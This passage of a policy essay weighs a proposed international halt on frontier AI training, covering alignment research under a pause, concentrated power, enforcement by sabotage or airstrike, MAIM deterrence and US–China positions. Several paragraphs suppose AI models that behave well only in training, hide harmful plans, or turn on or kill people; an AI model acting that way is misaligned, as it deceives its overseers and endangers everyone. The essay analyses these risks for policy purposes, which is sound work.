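Belrose's other main worry was that a pause would hinder alignment researchers, who learn by testing their ideas on real models. A pause in 2023 would have left them with GPT-4 or weaker. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 as a natural experiment. Researchers then had no general AI to study, and MIRI's theoretical work from that time failed by MIRI's own account. She expected a pause to bring back that kind of research, with plausible ideas becoming orthodox because nobody could test them.

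Amodei later compared work on 2023's models to studying psychology in bacteria. This supports her objection to a pause at that time but weakens her objection to a later one. Researchers who stopped training new models today would still have AIs that can work alone for hours and that already show many of the failures they want to understand.

Alignment researchers could also run many experiments under MIRI's limits. OpenAI's final training of the largest InstructGPT model took about 5 × 10²¹ operations, which is below the level at which monitoring starts. Larger experiments would be harder, because a new alignment method would have to be on the approved list before anyone could test it above 10²² operations. Belrose had predicted that governments would end up having to approve safety research. Officials would have had difficulty deciding whether to approve RLHF because it also advances capabilities,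 and the draft counts this kind of training among the methods used to create frontier models.

How much the lost experiments matter depends on how well alignment is going. Belrose thought it was going well. Developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. Training adjusts all those numbers, so she argued that it would almost certainly weaken a secret plan to kill people. Her reason was that such a plan doesn't help the model earn good ratings.

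A commenter replied that planning and gaining power do help with many tasks, and that an AI good at both might later turn on people. Nobody could reliably distinguish a model that had learned to behave well everywhere from one that had learned to do so only in training. Scher and colleagues likewise note that researchers can't say with any certainty why a model made a particular choice, even though they can read the numbers inside it.

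Whether ordinary development is steadily making AI safer matters more than any detail of the treaty. If it is, a halt delays that progress and adds new dangers, but if development is making AI more capable without making it safe, a halt is well worth the lost experiments.

### Power in few hands

Belrose later clarified that she would oppose even a successful global pause, because she thought the institutions needed to enforce it would make a permanent worldwide tyranny too likely.

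Scher and colleagues answer that the race also carries a greater risk of tyranny, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. The comparison is fair if somebody manages to align a superintelligence, but MIRI doesn't expect that to happen soon, and a superintelligence that kills everyone leaves nobody in power. On MIRI's view, the better answer to Belrose is that tyranny is a smaller danger than extinction.

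The draft treaty offers smaller countries little reassurance. The two-member council could amend it whenever both members agreed, while other countries could only make recommendations. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips. Either Washington or Beijing could also prolong the halt indefinitely by refusing to relax the limits. MIRI's researchers regard that veto as protection against short-term pressure, and it is, but it would also let either government prolong the halt for reasons unrelated to safety.

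Better rules could reduce this danger, for example by giving other countries votes or making the halt lapse unless the members renew it. But both changes would make the treaty easier to weaken. This danger grows as enforcement improves, unlike the worry about work moving abroad.

### The risk of war

A treaty that covers countries that never signed it needs some way to enforce the halt on them. Belrose quoted Yudkowsky's view that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and feared that countries inside a pause would be tempted to go to war with those outside it.

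One article of MIRI's draft sets out how members could stop a project. Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council would normally come first. If they failed, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. The member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would end the attack, and it couldn't use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members would agree not to retaliate.

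Scher and colleagues think it is safer to write this down than to leave countries guessing. They cite the cyberattack that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In both cases strong countries attacked a weaker one that had no nuclear weapons, so these precedents don't show what would happen if the suspected data centre were in China or the US. Scher and colleagues themselves caution that a precedent shows a measure is feasible, not that it will work.

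Each member could also attack on its own, and the council would review the attack afterwards. This brings back the unilateralist's curse. If ten countries can attack and each has an independent 2% chance of wrongly concluding that a project is dangerous, the chance that at least one does so is about 18%. Requiring a second country to agree before any strike would remove most of that risk, though it would delay the response in a real emergency.

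### Deterrence by sabotage

Some people expect countries to restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war it couldn't survive. A country that gets a superintelligence first might dominate the others, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and they could already do so with cyberattacks.

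The threat of sabotage is meant to work by making a race unprofitable. Suppose a country values a successful project at 100 and has to spend 30 on it. If rivals have a 20% chance of wrecking the project, its expected value is 80, so the country goes ahead. If they have an 80% chance, the expected value is only 20, less than the country would spend, so it has no reason to start.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising because, unlike a race, it slows both sides. But it finds it implausible that sabotage could stop progress permanently, and it warns that deterrence could lead to military escalation. If developers learn to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage, two rival countries could stop each other only by bombing data centres. That would be very unstable, because each would have to decide quickly whether the other's project had become dangerous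 enough to attack.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are calling for attacks. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist whether or not anyone wants it, as analysts of nuclear deterrence did. They contrast their proposal with plans to seize a monopoly on superintelligence and with a pivotal act that melts the world's chips. They argue that, with careful management, countries can discourage dangerous projects without carrying out the threat.

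This reasonably answers the charge of warmongering but only partly answers the charge of instability. A description can't be dangerous in the way a plan can, but the authors also recommend ways to build on the situation they describe. MIRI's agreement is backed by a similar threat but has an important advantage, because members would have agreed in advance what is illegal and inspectors could correct a false alarm. Under pure deterrence, each country has to guess what its rivals will tolerate. The advantage of deterrence is that no country has to sign anything.

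### What governments and companies say

Neither of the two governments that would run MIRI's agreement is close to accepting it. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He also said AI had some bad elements that needed careful management. At the same gathering, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk".

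China's government uses warmer language about cooperation. Xi Jinping said in the summer that AI should always remain under human control, and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But when Amodei proposed in September to slow down while keeping chips from China, the Chinese foreign ministry accused people like him of "fearmongering". In the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the US also restricts China's access to computing power.

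In September, the US and China decided to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, who thought this might already be close to the most that relations allow. In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither step limits what anyone can train, so both are closer to the first stage of MIRI's plan, which begins with measures to build confidence and works up to a ban.

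US chip restrictions slow China down, but they could also undermine a treaty. A few days before the November meeting, the US tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to make its own. MIRI's plan for tracking new chips relies on a small number of suppliers, so a separate Chinese industry would make a treaty harder to verify.

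The companies have moved further than the governments. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a global mechanism for pausing AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Altman said he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories said that no company was in a position to slow down alone. They were also asking for less than MIRI wants. Amodei says he wants slower progress rather than a halt.

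Whether "we will if they will" is enough depends on what each side wants. Suppose a country values a joint halt at 3, a joint race at 1 and stopping alone at 0. If racing alone is worth 4, it will cheat even if it is certain its rival has stopped. That is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline, and only penalties can solve it. If racing alone is worth 2, because a superintelligence endangers its makers too, the country prefers to stop as long as it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Good inspections would then be enough.

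Belrose assumes the first case, because any country that refuses to sign could gain enormous economic and military advantages. MIRI assumes that leaders would see themselves in the second case once they understood the danger. Trump's remark in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" suggests that MIRI has not yet persuaded him.

### What a campaign is likely to produce

Campaigners can't control what governments do with their arguments. One of Belrose's critics suggested that a national pause could be a stopgap until countries agreed on something stronger. Belrose asked in the comments what would happen if that agreement never came, and whether the result would be worse than no pause.

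The effect of a halt can depend heavily on whether other countries join it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers in one country have a 60% chance of building the first AGI, with a 10% risk of catastrophe if they do. Developers elsewhere have the other 40%, with a 20% risk. The overall risk is 14%. If the first country stops alone and never catches up, the overall risk rises to 20%. If all countries stop under a treaty that works fairly well, the risk falls to 6%, including the danger from cheating and war.

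If a campaign has a chance *x* of producing the treaty and a chance *y* of producing the one-country pause, it changes the risk by 6*y* − 8*x* percentage points. It therefore lowers the risk if *x* is more than three-quarters of *y*. A campaign with a 5% chance of each lowers the risk by 0.1 points. If the chance of the one-country pause is 10% instead, the campaign raises the risk by 0.2 points.

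The treaty looks unlikely at present, but so does a long one-country pause, because the US government opposes both. A short pause would also do less harm than the example assumes, because a country that is six months ahead can pause for three months and still be ahead.

Campaigners can lower *y* by asking for laws that take effect only when rival countries accept the same limits and inspections. If the rivals never accept, such a law does nothing, but it doesn't give the lead to anyone more reckless. MIRI already asks for a worldwide shutdown rather than a national one, which makes its campaign safer than the pause Belrose feared, though governments could still adopt only the national part of its proposal.
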